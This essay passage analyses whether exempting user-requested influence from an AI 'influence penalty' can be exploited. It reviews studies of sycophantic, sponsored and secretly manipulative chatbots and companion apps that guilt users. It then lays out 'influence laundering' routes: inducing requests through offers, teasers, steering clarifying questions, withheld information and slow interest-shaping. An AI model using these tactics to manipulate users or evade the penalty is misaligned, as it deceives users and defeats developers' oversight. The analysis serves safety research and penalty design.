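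*The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* found that people rated unsolicited advice as less useful and were less likely to follow it, both in a survey about advice they had recently received and in a study of hypothetical scenarios. Outcomes were also better when people had wanted advice, which isn't the same as having asked for it.

Part of the gap may arise because people choose good advisers to ask. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, who typically made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. They moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Participants in such experiments usually receive advice without having to ask, but they normally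 know in advance that it is coming (Rebholz and Hütter, 2022, *The advice less taken*). The percentages therefore describe something between requested and unsolicited advice.

Two studies allow a rough comparison of AI advice people could request with AI advice they couldn't choose. In one experiment from *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants could request or decline advice, and in another, chance decided whether they received it. Participants ended up about equally confident in both experiments, and the effect of advice on confidence did not detectably differ (p = 0.29). *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong. This happened both when participants could request the advice and when they couldn't avoid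 it.

Neither study measured how far beliefs moved, and both comparisons are between separate experiments. But the studies give no sign that people are more wary of AI advice when they chose to get it. If AI resembles a human adviser in this respect, the exemption would remove the penalty from the advice people are most willing to follow.

### How far does one answer move a belief?

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 American adults 24 claims each. Participants rated their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, read one AI response and rated the claim again. Half the claims were factual, and the AI always answered those correctly. The rest were opinions, and the AI supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it otherwise. The participants hadn't asked about these claims. The researchers told them to imagine that they were fact-checkers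 or members of a discussion board.

Participants' ratings of factual claims moved an average of 15.4 points towards the AI's position, and the share of claims on which they agreed with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Since the AI was always right about these claims, participants' accuracy rose by the same amount. On opinions, ratings moved 10.9 points and agreement rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. This result is less reassuring because participants moved towards whichever side the researchers had assigned to the AI.

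No group rated the claims twice without reading a response, so some of the movement may have come from people thinking again. Comparing six versions of each response, which varied in detail and tone, gives stronger evidence that the responses themselves had an effect. Responses with several facts, statistics and sources moved people an estimated 3.7 points further than sparse ones. Neutral wording moved them 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic wording and 10.6 for hedged wording.

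So the plain, well-sourced answer a user hopes for is also the kind that moves beliefs most. A designer can't detect strong influence by looking for an overconfident tone. Participants who began with weak views also moved further than those with firm ones. People who ask questions are often unsure, so real users may move further than these participants did.

People also act on what they hear. *Tailored to you* (2026), in its review of earlier research, describes a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But in another study it describes, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

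### Answers from an agent with something to gain

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that, unlike the AI in Wu and colleagues' experiment, had a stake in what participants concluded. The 233 participants received ready-made questions about hypothetical situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each question came with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

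All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. One had instructions to help. Another had secret instructions to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking with the agent that had only the secret instructions, compared with 12.8% after talking with the helpful one. The gap was also large in the financial scenarios, though the paper reports it as 62.3% against 35.8% in its abstract and 61.4% against 28.3% in its results.

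The list of tactics did not clearly change how often people switched. Between 76% and 87% of participants considered the manipulative agents helpful. But nobody in this trial needed a fitness tracker or had a real quarrel with a friend, so participants had less reason than real users to resist bad advice.

The experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* came closer to a real request. Its 1,035 British and American participants picked a question from a list the researchers had written, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The model had either a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, a benign one, such as pointing out cheaper options, or, for comparison, none. In half of the six conditions, it also had a profile of the participant. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100,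 for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

Ratings rose by only 3.3 points on average, and the median change was close to zero. But the standard deviation was about 22 points, so some people's ratings changed a lot. Part of that spread is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. The figures also pool all six conditions, including those with opposite aims, so they don't show how much the hidden aims affected ratings.

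Manipulative tactics were a poor guide to influence when the researchers applied existing tests for manipulation and deception to the transcripts. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, tracked how much people's beliefs changed, and its correlation was weak, at 0.137. The scores for manipulative tactics, lying and truthfulness all had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

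Asking a language model to predict the change directly worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the predictions were still off by 14 to 17 points on average. An influence penalty depends on such estimates, so it would often be wrong about how much an answer influenced someone.

The most realistic requests came from shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers assigned the task, but participants looked for books they might like and expected to receive the one they picked. They did not know that the researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

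| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

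If people had chosen at random, the first column would show about 20%. The accuracy scores count anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the rate, but the rate more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to sell. The five models did not differ significantly.

Disclosure did little to protect people. The labels and warning lowered the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.47 after correction for multiple comparisons). This comparison is also slightly weaker because the labelled group took part two weeks after the unlabelled one. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with the search engine, and fewer of them noticed anything.

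The models rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, but the behaviors most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues didn't control which behaviors the models used, so the association may not be causal.

An exemption based on the scope of the question would allow almost all of this. In the medicine example, brand X lay outside a question about alcohol, so the formula penalized the pitch. But a shopper who asks which book to read is asking about the whole catalogue, so moving their confidence from one title to another is what they requested. A condition on truth would stop few of these pitches. Separate allowances for each belief might do better, because a reference model without a sponsor would seldom push the same books.

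The stakes were low, and someone choosing among thousands of novels may not care much which one they get. Choosing a book also doesn't mean believing it is the best. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, 30% to 39% of participants kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, but most people who had wanted to keep their book still did.

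### What people ask for in real conversations

None of these participants had brought a problem of their own to an AI, as users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, often do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, ACS Research and the University of Toronto, looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Language models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. In a validation test, over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

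Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases of all kinds together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. The researchers consider the percentage a lower bound, because people who are misled may never find out, or may not come back to say so.

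Users usually asked for this influence. In conversations that risked creating false beliefs, users most often sought confirmation of a suspicion, received it and built on it. Claude seldom made things up in these exchanges and more often agreed too readily. Sharma and colleagues call active seeking "nearly universal" in conversations where the risk concerned value judgements. People asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me", and rarely challenged the answers.

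All of those questions would qualify for the exemption. About one conversation in 300 also showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. The risk of disempowerment tended to rise with vulnerability, so some of the people whose requests would lift the penalty may be unable to give valid consent.

The study shows that an exemption limited to requested influence would still cover the harmful cases. It doesn't show that requests make influence more dangerous, because it had no comparison group of people who received the same influence without asking for it. People begin nearly every conversation with an assistant by asking for something, so requests would be common in harmful conversations even if they did not make influence more dangerous.

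In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers commonly train models on this kind of approval, so an exemption could remove the penalty in the conversations where training already rewards telling people what they want to hear.

### True answers that lead to a false belief

A condition on truth would penalize false reassurances and invented studies, but a chatbot can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell, as Daphne did when Charles asked about the shop. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether a chatbot could mislead a perfectly rational user this way. Their chatbot tends to agree with whatever the user has just said, without promoting any particular belief of its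 own.

Suppose that vaccines are safe and that the user starts out 50% confident of this. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

1. The user says either that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. The probability of each statement matches the user's current belief.
2. The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
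3. The chatbot truthfully reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever better supports what the user just said.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

Another setting controls how often the chatbot is sycophantic, from never to always. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of this setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood.

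True reports can have this effect. Suppose the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for that view 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can report such evidence whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the view, which happens 64% of the time. Each such report multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so twelve more reports for this falsehood than against it are enough to raise their belief from 50% to over 99%. As their belief grows, they express it more often, and the chatbot supports it more often.

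Under these assumptions, if the conversation could go on forever, an impartial chatbot would bring fewer than 1% of users to false certainty, while an always sycophantic one would bring about 15% there. In the 100-round simulations, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often from its replies. These users became falsely certain less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot once at least a fifth of replies were sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts misled them more often than one that could also invent evidence. The researchers suspect that users find it harder to notice when a chatbot selects true facts than when it invents evidence.

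*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related mechanism in which a user suggests a pattern, the AI produces examples that fit it, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence. The user becomes more confident even though the examples didn't test the idea.

The simulation shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend on them. Real users can also ask a doctor or look elsewhere. The simulated user states opinions instead of asking questions, although a remark such as "I'm having doubts about the flu shot" often works as a request for information.

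Every reply is true and on the subject the user raised, so a designer who checked only scope and the truth of each sentence would exempt the whole conversation. Checking the user's final confidence against the evidence, as for exaggerated answers, would catch the problem only if the evidence included what the chatbot left out. In the model, a user who saw both pieces of evidence in every round would almost certainly approach the truth.

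It is still unclear whether asking makes people easier for AI to sway, because none of these studies compared belief change from the same AI message with and without a request. But a request is poor evidence that an answer's influence will be mild or harmless. All the shoppers who used a chatbot asked it for a book, but far more of them chose a sponsored one when the chatbot had instructions to sell. A designer deciding how much influence to exempt needs to know both whether the user asked and what the agent gains from the user's conclusion.

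## How can an agent bring about the requests that exempt it?

A penalty that exempts only the beliefs a question covers stops an agent from adding an unrequested sales pitch to its answer about the medicine, but the agent can still get the user to ask for the pitch. Suppose the agent answers honestly, leaves out brand X and ends with "Would you like to know which alternative I suggest?" If the user says yes, they have asked about the best alternative, so the penalty no longer covers raising their confidence that brand X is the best one.

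As before, the honest answer earns 1. The pitch earns 0.5 and changes the user's beliefs by about 0.38 nats. If half of users accept the offer, making it adds 0.25 to the agent's average score.

| What the agent does | Score at a weight of 2 | Score at a weight of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers and adds the pitch | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| Answers, makes the offer, and pitches if the user says yes | 1.25 | 1.25 |

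A higher penalty weight makes the unprompted pitch a worse choice but doesn't affect the offer. Even if the offer irritated users enough to reduce the agent's reward by 0.1, making it would still increase the agent's expected reward if more than one user in five accepted. The agent could also mention the brand in the offer and incur only a small penalty. If "Would you like to know why I suggest brand X?" raised the user's confidence in the brand from 0.2 to 0.25, the penalty at a weight of 2 would be about 0.015, because KL divergence is very small for small shifts.

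In influence laundering, an agent brings about a request so that influence that the penalty would otherwise have covered counts as requested. Such a request is induced, meaning the user would not have made it, or would have made it differently, without the agent's earlier behaviour. Many induced requests are harmless. For example, an agent that asks "Shall I put that in a table?" induces a request but gains no influence from it.

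Training can produce this behavior even if the agent doesn't intend it and has no notion of a penalty. During training, some of the agent's replies will end with an offer. If conversations that contain an offer earn more reward on average, training makes offers more common, especially on subjects where the later answer earns reward. This requires training to credit the offer with reward that arrives after the user says yes. If the developer scores each reply separately, the offer gets no such credit, but offers could still become more common if the people or models doing the scoring give higher scores to replies that contain them.

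A user who says yes to an agent's offer may really want to know, whatever prompted the wish, but the yes is weaker evidence of this than a question the user thought of. Suppose a quarter of users already want advice about alternatives. A fifth of them would ask for it unprompted, as would 1% of the other users, so about 87% of the people who ask wanted the advice. Now suppose the agent offers the advice to everyone, and 80% of those who already want it accept, along with 40% of the rest. Half of all users say yes, as in the example above, but only 40% of the people who accept wanted the advice beforehand. These numbers are invented, but the pattern will hold whenever accepting an offer takes much less effort than thinking of a question.

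### Offers and teasers

Offers have become a routine part of using ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) analysed nearly 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025. The conversations were donated by 300 people, who had obtained their chat histories through the right of access in European data-protection law. Each donor had at least 100 conversations, so the sample consists of fairly heavy users.

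The researchers counted ChatGPT as steering a conversation if it ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for more information. GPT-4o then labelled whether the user went along in each exchange. Users followed ChatGPT's lead in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored or declined it in 24.6%. ChatGPT didn't try to steer in the other 57.1%. So users went along with about 43% of the attempts, close to the half assumed in the medicine example.

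That rate is probably too high for offers, for two reasons. The definition includes questions such as "What is your budget?", which an assistant may need to ask before it can help and users have good reason to answer. The analysis also left out conversations with only one exchange, so it missed people who read an offer and closed the window.

The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards. A rise that large is hard to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. In a hand-checked sample of 50 conversations, the steering labels were right 75% of the time. Conversations that involved steering also got longer over the period, which makes at least one accepted suggestion more likely even if users accept no more suggestions per reply. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the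 figures refer to conversations or to individual exchanges.

Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of conversations where they treated ChatGPT as a companion, 34.4% where they treated it as an assistant carrying out tasks, and 25.3% where they treated it as an adviser. Someone asking about a medicine is probably looking for an adviser, so the true acceptance rate in the medicine example may be well below half.

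A request would be more clearly induced if it came from someone who had just said they wanted nothing more. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how chatbots designed as friends or partners respond when people say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps, exchange four pairs of messages and then say goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of the 1,200 farewells with an emotionally manipulative tactic. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something to stay for, such as a remark that the chatbot had taken a selfie, followed by "Do you want to see it?"

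A user who replies "Show me" has made a request, so if the exemption depends only on the latest message, it covers whatever the chatbot says next about the selfie.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as ordinary ones. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, rather than enjoyment. Only the part due to curiosity resembles an induced request, because an angry user who stays to argue hasn't asked for anything. Participants also considered the tactics manipulative and said they would be more likely to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Developers therefore have some commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but that reason weakens as the tactics get subtler.

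General-purpose assistants have used milder hooks. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to what it called ChatGPT's most-used model. Thirteen days later, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed the model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

The entry is one sentence long and gives no figures or reasons. It shows that the phrasing was common enough for OpenAI to want less of it, but not how the model came to use it. Training on users' approval could have produced it, and so could imitation of web articles written to attract clicks. The differences between the three examples also matter for an exemption, because "If you want…" can introduce an ordinary offer that the user is free to ignore, while "You'll never believe…" makes the user want to know the answer before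 they have any idea whether it is worth having.

### Suggested questions

Many chatbots display a few questions under each answer for the user to tap. An agent that chooses these questions could mislead someone even if its answers are all true, fair and requested.

Suppose ten true facts bear on the claim that brand X is the best painkiller for the user, five for it and five against. Each favourable fact is twice as likely to hold if the claim is true as if it is false, so learning it doubles the user's odds on the claim, while learning an unfavourable fact halves them. A user who starts with a probability of 0.5 and learns all ten facts ends at 0.5.

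The agent suggests three questions, such as "How quickly does brand X work?", and the honest answer to each is one of the favourable facts. The user taps all three. The user's odds rise from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8, so their confidence rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, 0.80 and then 0.89.

The penalty on this is zero. The user asked how quickly brand X works, and the answer settled only that. Their higher opinion of the brand follows from what they already believed about the importance of speed, so it is exempt, like the loss of trust in the doctor. If the agent had argued for brand X unasked and raised that opinion by the same amount, the change would have been about 0.34 nats and the penalty 0.69 at a weight of 2.

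The user makes this error by ignoring how the agent chose the questions. Suppose the user knew that there were ten facts and that the agent would suggest questions about three favourable ones whenever it could find them. The user could then infer from the three answers only that at least three of the ten facts were favourable. If each fact independently favours the claim with probability 2/3 when the claim is true and 1/3 when it is false, finding at least three favourable facts is nearly certain if the claim is true and has about a 70% chance if it is false. The user's confidence should therefore rise only to about 0.59. Few people will know enough about an agent's habits to make that correction.

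In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot misled users by choosing which truths to report. Here the bias lies in which questions the agent suggested. Its answers can be entirely impartial, so a designer who checked each one against its question would find nothing wrong.

In 2024, the AI search engine Perplexity began selling such suggestions to advertisers as a test in the United States. It showed users follow-up questions labelled "sponsored", and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* gives the example "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?" Indeed, a job-search site, was one of the first advertisers. MediaPost's *Perplexity Begins Testing AI Engine Sponsored Ads With Major Brands* reported that Perplexity's own system would generate the answers and that sponsors would not write or edit them. According to Search Engine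 Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*, the company needed the money to share revenue with publishers, because subscriptions didn't bring in enough.

Perplexity's arrangement kept advertisers away from the answers but let them pay to influence what people asked. Even an accurate answer to the Indeed question has the user thinking about Indeed rather than its competitors. If Perplexity's system had been under an influence penalty that exempted requests, tapping the sponsored question would have made the whole answer exempt.

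EMARKETER reports that Perplexity stopped taking on new advertisers in October 2025, when it was struggling to make money from AI search. It began phasing out the ads at the end of that year because it was worried about users' trust, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* adds that the company has no plans to bring them back, though it may reconsider. The episode shows that advertisers saw value in having an AI system suggest a question, but it isn't evidence that the suggestions changed anyone's beliefs.

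People may rarely accept suggestions that take some effort to reach. *WallM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and how its first 96 users behaved. Each answer came with a button that fetched six AI-written follow-up questions. The first two were shown right away, and the other four were behind a second button. When follow-ups were available, users chose one as their next action only 4.3% of the time. At that rate, the agent would still have an incentive to make the offer in the medicine example, but a weak one, because the offer would add about 0.02 to its score instead of 0.25.

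Users who picked a suggestion chose one of the two on display 89% of the time. Eltigani and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the six questions, so the first two may simply have been better. But the figure fits the common finding that people choose what they see first, and it implies that whoever orders the suggestions largely decides which ones people ask. The researchers also point to a chatbot for community health workers in India, where related questions opened directly from each answer and most of the questions people asked were suggestions. So the acceptance rate seems to depend heavily on the interface, which the developer controls.

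### Clarifying questions

An agent can also shape a request by asking what the user means. It might ask someone looking for a painkiller, "Do you want something fast or something long-lasting?" If the user says "fast" and brand X is the fastest, recommending brand X gives them what they asked for. But they never said that speed mattered more to them than price or stomach irritation.

*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models this mathematically. A platform has a set of items and earns a different amount from each. Neither the platform nor the user yet knows how much each item is worth to the user. In each round the platform asks a question, which the model represents as a way of dividing the remaining items into groups. The user can tell the average value of each group but can't see the items inside it, and picks the group with the highest average. The platform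 then divides that group, and this repeats until one item is left.

Suppose a user is choosing among four painkillers that are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to them, and the agent earns most from the one worth 6. If the agent asks, "Would you like this one, or something else?", the user compares 6 with the average of the other three, which is about 4.7. They choose the one worth 6 and never find out that another was worth 10. If the agent had first asked them to choose between the best two and the worst two, they would have picked the best two, which average 8, and then the painkiller worth 10.

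In both conversations the user made the best available choice at every step. Banchio and colleagues prove that this always holds in their model, in the sense that the user never wishes they had picked a different group in an earlier round. A designer therefore couldn't detect the steering by asking users whether they regretted any reply.

The model also limits how far an agent can steer the user. Because the user always picks the group with the highest average, the average value of the remaining items never falls. The final item is therefore worth at least the average of the original set, which is 5 here, so no series of questions could lead this user to the painkillers worth 3 or 1. But an agent that knew the user's values could bring about any choice worth 5 or more with a single question.

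Without that knowledge, the agent has to guess. If it always recommends its most profitable item first, some users will reject that item, which puts the next most profitable one out of reach. The best policy in the model is to choose the recommendation at random, with higher odds for more profitable items. With *n* items, this guarantees the platform at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could have earned by knowing the user's values, or a third for four painkillers. Detailed knowledge of a user would presumably let an agent do better, which makes steering a greater worry in assistants that remember past conversations.

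Users are better protected if they can go elsewhere. When they may leave for something better, the platform's best policy is to show some of them lists of three or more options, and it never gains by hiding an item. But if they have no alternative and don't know that anything is missing, its best policy is to show them only the item it profits from most. Someone who gets all their advice from one assistant is closer to the second situation.

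This model is theoretical, and Banchio and colleagues don't claim that it describes a real product. Their user can only answer the platform's questions, whereas a real user can type "Compare all four." The model is still useful here because it represents a question as a partition into groups, and the scope of a request is also a partition. A user who picks one of the groups appears to set the scope of their request, but the agent defined the groups.

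### Incomplete answers, vague requests and standing permission

An agent can prompt a user to ask a second question by leaving something out of its first answer. If a user asks whether a medicine interacts with alcohol, the agent could say, "Yes, though some of the alternatives don't." That is true and relevant, and many users would reply, "Which ones?" The agent has then obtained the request that exempts it without offering to name the alternatives. Training can encourage this even if the agent has nothing to promote, because if every satisfactory answer gets a reward of 1, an explanation split across three answers gets 3.

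There is little evidence for this route. The phrase "I can tell you these three things that…", from OpenAI's note, refers to information that the reply doesn't give. But an assistant may leave out details just to keep its answer short, and an answer that anticipated every further question would be tiresome to read. An omission counts as holding something back here only if the user needed the missing information to understand the answer they got.

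When a request is vague, an agent can get the permission it needs without prompting the user to ask for anything. "Can you help with my headaches?" might be about causes, treatments, or whether to see a doctor. If agents may choose how to interpret the question, an agent with a stake in brand X will treat it as a request for a product.

Such requests are common. In a sample of questions typed to the WhatsApp chatbot, about 22% needed some context to interpret, for example "what would be a good multivitamin in my case?" In 36% of those cases, the earlier conversation contained nothing relevant, so the chatbot had to guess or ask. An agent in that position could choose the reading that suited it, though Eltigani and colleagues don't suggest that their chatbot did this.

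An agent could also ask for permission once and use it many times. Suppose an assistant asks each new user, "Shall I let you know when I spot a better option?" If a fifth of users say yes and the assistant later makes each of them 20 exempt pitches worth 0.5 apiece, it gains an average of 2 per user from that one question, eight times what it gained from the offer about alternatives. New users also can't easily judge the question, because they haven't yet seen what the assistant regards as a better option.

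The WhatsApp chatbot provides some evidence of how much difference an ongoing permission can make. For about two months it sent every user a daily message with a popular question and a button that fetched the answer. Users could opt out but didn't have to opt in. In the 24 hours after a message, 56% of sessions began with a selection from the chatbot's buttons or lists rather than a typed question, compared with only 16% at other times.

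Eltigani and colleagues didn't randomize the days they sent messages, and they sent them early in the project, when people may have been more inclined to explore the menus. So the messages may not have caused the whole difference. The messages didn't keep people interested for long, either. Of the 47 users whose activity the researchers examined in detail, 33 had their last session during the two months of daily messages. The questions also came from other users, not from a company with something to sell. But the figures suggest that a system that contacts people first can have a large effect on how they start a conversation.

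### Shaping what the user is interested in

The slowest way for an agent to bring about a request also leaves the least evidence. Over several months, an assistant could mention in passing that some painkillers contain additives, that people react to them differently, and that newer brands leave them out. One day the user asks which painkiller has the fewest additives. Nothing in that conversation prompted the question, and the user would sincerely describe it as their own.

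An influence penalty is badly suited to catching this, because a new interest in additives may be neither a belief nor a preference. The agent can also reduce the penalty on belief changes by spreading them out. If it raised the user's confidence in brand X from 0.2 to 0.6 in ten equal steps, each measured from where the last one ended, the changes would total about 0.036 nats, less than a tenth of the 0.38 nats for the same increase in a single pitch. Measuring from the start of a conversation to its end doesn't help if the ten steps occur in ten conversations.

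Ashton and Franklin similarly worry that a recommender would change people's meta-preferences first. Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender did shift the tastes of simulated users.

Real users' interests have changed over the years they have used chatbots. In the donated ChatGPT histories, each person raised a steadily wider range of subjects, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. Conversations with GPT-4o involved health (up 33%) and role-play (up 186%) more often than those with the earlier GPT-3.5, and programming less often (down 52%). Over roughly the same period, the share of messages in which ChatGPT sounded human, for example by expressing feelings or speaking of itself as a person, rose from about 30% to about 60%.

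The model may have drawn people into new subjects, but there are simpler explanations. GPT-4o added voice conversation and could handle more kinds of task. People tend to find new uses for a tool as they get used to it, and programmers may have moved to specialised products. Karnam and colleagues observed these trends without a comparison group, so their study can't separate these causes. Slow shaping therefore has the weakest evidence of the routes. It would also be the hardest to study, because a researcher would need to know what people would have been curious about otherwise.

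### Has any assistant done this to escape a penalty?

No evidence shows that an assistant has ever induced a request to escape an influence penalty. The studies of ChatGPT, companion apps and the WhatsApp chatbot did not test for this, and they do not indicate that any of those systems was trained with such a penalty. Companion apps earn more when people stay longer, Perplexity needed advertising revenue, and the WhatsApp researchers wanted to see which features people would use. Those motives are enough to explain what each system did.

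The studies show that assistants often prompt people to continue and that people often go along, but they did not measure whether the answer to a question the assistant had induced changed what anyone believed. Karnam and colleagues recorded whether users took up a suggestion, De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed and how much they wrote, and Eltigani and colleagues counted selections.

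Laundering is still a real possibility. Language models already make offers, suggest questions and write teasers, and an exemption would reward them for doing so on the subjects where the penalty was supposed to restrain them. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an agent that is rewarded for recommending brand X, both under an influence penalty but only one with the exemption. If the exempt copy learned to prompt more questions about painkillers than the other copy did, but no more questions about anything else, that would be good evidence of laundering.

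### The case for helpful suggestions

A designer could respond by discouraging agents from prompting any questions, but this would make the agents much less useful. People who are new to a subject often don't know what to ask. Eltigani and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which non-experts struggled to put their questions to a chatbot, and suggested questions are one way to help. A patient who has never heard that grapefruit can interfere with some medicines won't ask about it. The philosophy student who can't list the positions on free will needs to be told which questions philosophers have found worth asking.

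Clarifying questions are even harder to do without. The person who wanted a multivitamin "in my case" would get a poor recommendation from an assistant that never asked about their diet or health. Similarly, Banchio writes in an article for Bocconi University that an assistant that asks about budget and taste can be remarkably effective at finding the right restaurant, provided that it is trying to find the right one for the user. His model applies whether or not the platform's goal is selfish.

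Suggestions also leave people more freedom than the main alternative, an assistant that volunteers everything it considers important. Users can ignore an offer in a second, and in the ChatGPT histories they did so more often than not. Someone who has just learned of an unplanned pregnancy may prefer "Would you like to talk through the options?" to an unrequested account of all of them. A rule that penalized offers as heavily as unrequested accounts would push an assistant towards lecturing people or leaving them without help.

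What the agent suggests matters more than whether it suggests anything. In the example with ten facts, suggesting two questions with favourable answers and two with unfavourable ones would have left the user at 0.5 and better informed. Sometimes, though, even the content of an offer doesn't show whether the agent is trying to steer the user. A pharmacist who has just told a customer not to drink alcohol with a medicine might ask, "Would you like to know which alternative I suggest?" This is considerate if the pharmacist has no stake in the sale, but an agent paid to promote brand X could use the same words.

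## How do existing rules tell a genuine request from a prompted one?

Drug and finance regulators faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In the United States, a drug company may not promote a medicine for a use that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't approved, but it may answer a doctor who asks about such a use. In the European Union, a foreign investment firm normally needs authorisation to serve clients, unless the client approaches it first. Both rules exempt influence that someone requested, which gives companies a reason to prompt requests.

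### Questions about unapproved uses of a drug

FDA approves each drug for particular uses. Doctors may generally prescribe it for other, "off-label" uses, but the manufacturer may not promote them. However, the manufacturer often has the best information about off-label uses, and some are standard medical care. FDA has therefore accepted since at least 1982 that a company may answer unsolicited questions about them.

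FDA's *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information About Prescription Drugs* (2011) classifies a request as unsolicited only if it comes from someone "completely independent of the relevant firm". If the company or its representatives prompted the request "in any way", it is solicited, and FDA may treat it as evidence that the company intends the drug for an unapproved use.

FDA's examples of prompting include some quite indirect methods:

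- A sales representative mentions an off-label use and invites the doctor to request more information.
- A company puts up a sign such as "Coming Soon, a new use for Product X".
- A company gives out a phone number or web address whose wording hints that it has off-label information.
- A company encourages bloggers to write about an off-label use, and their readers then ask about it.
- A company's website has menus of diseases that call up prepared answers, some of them about off-label uses.

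In the last example, the visitor chooses the disease, but from a menu the company wrote, much as a chatbot user taps a suggested question. By this standard, a user who says yes to "Would you like to know which alternative I suggest?" has made a solicited request. So has a user who asks "Which ones?" because the agent remarked that some alternatives don't interact with alcohol.

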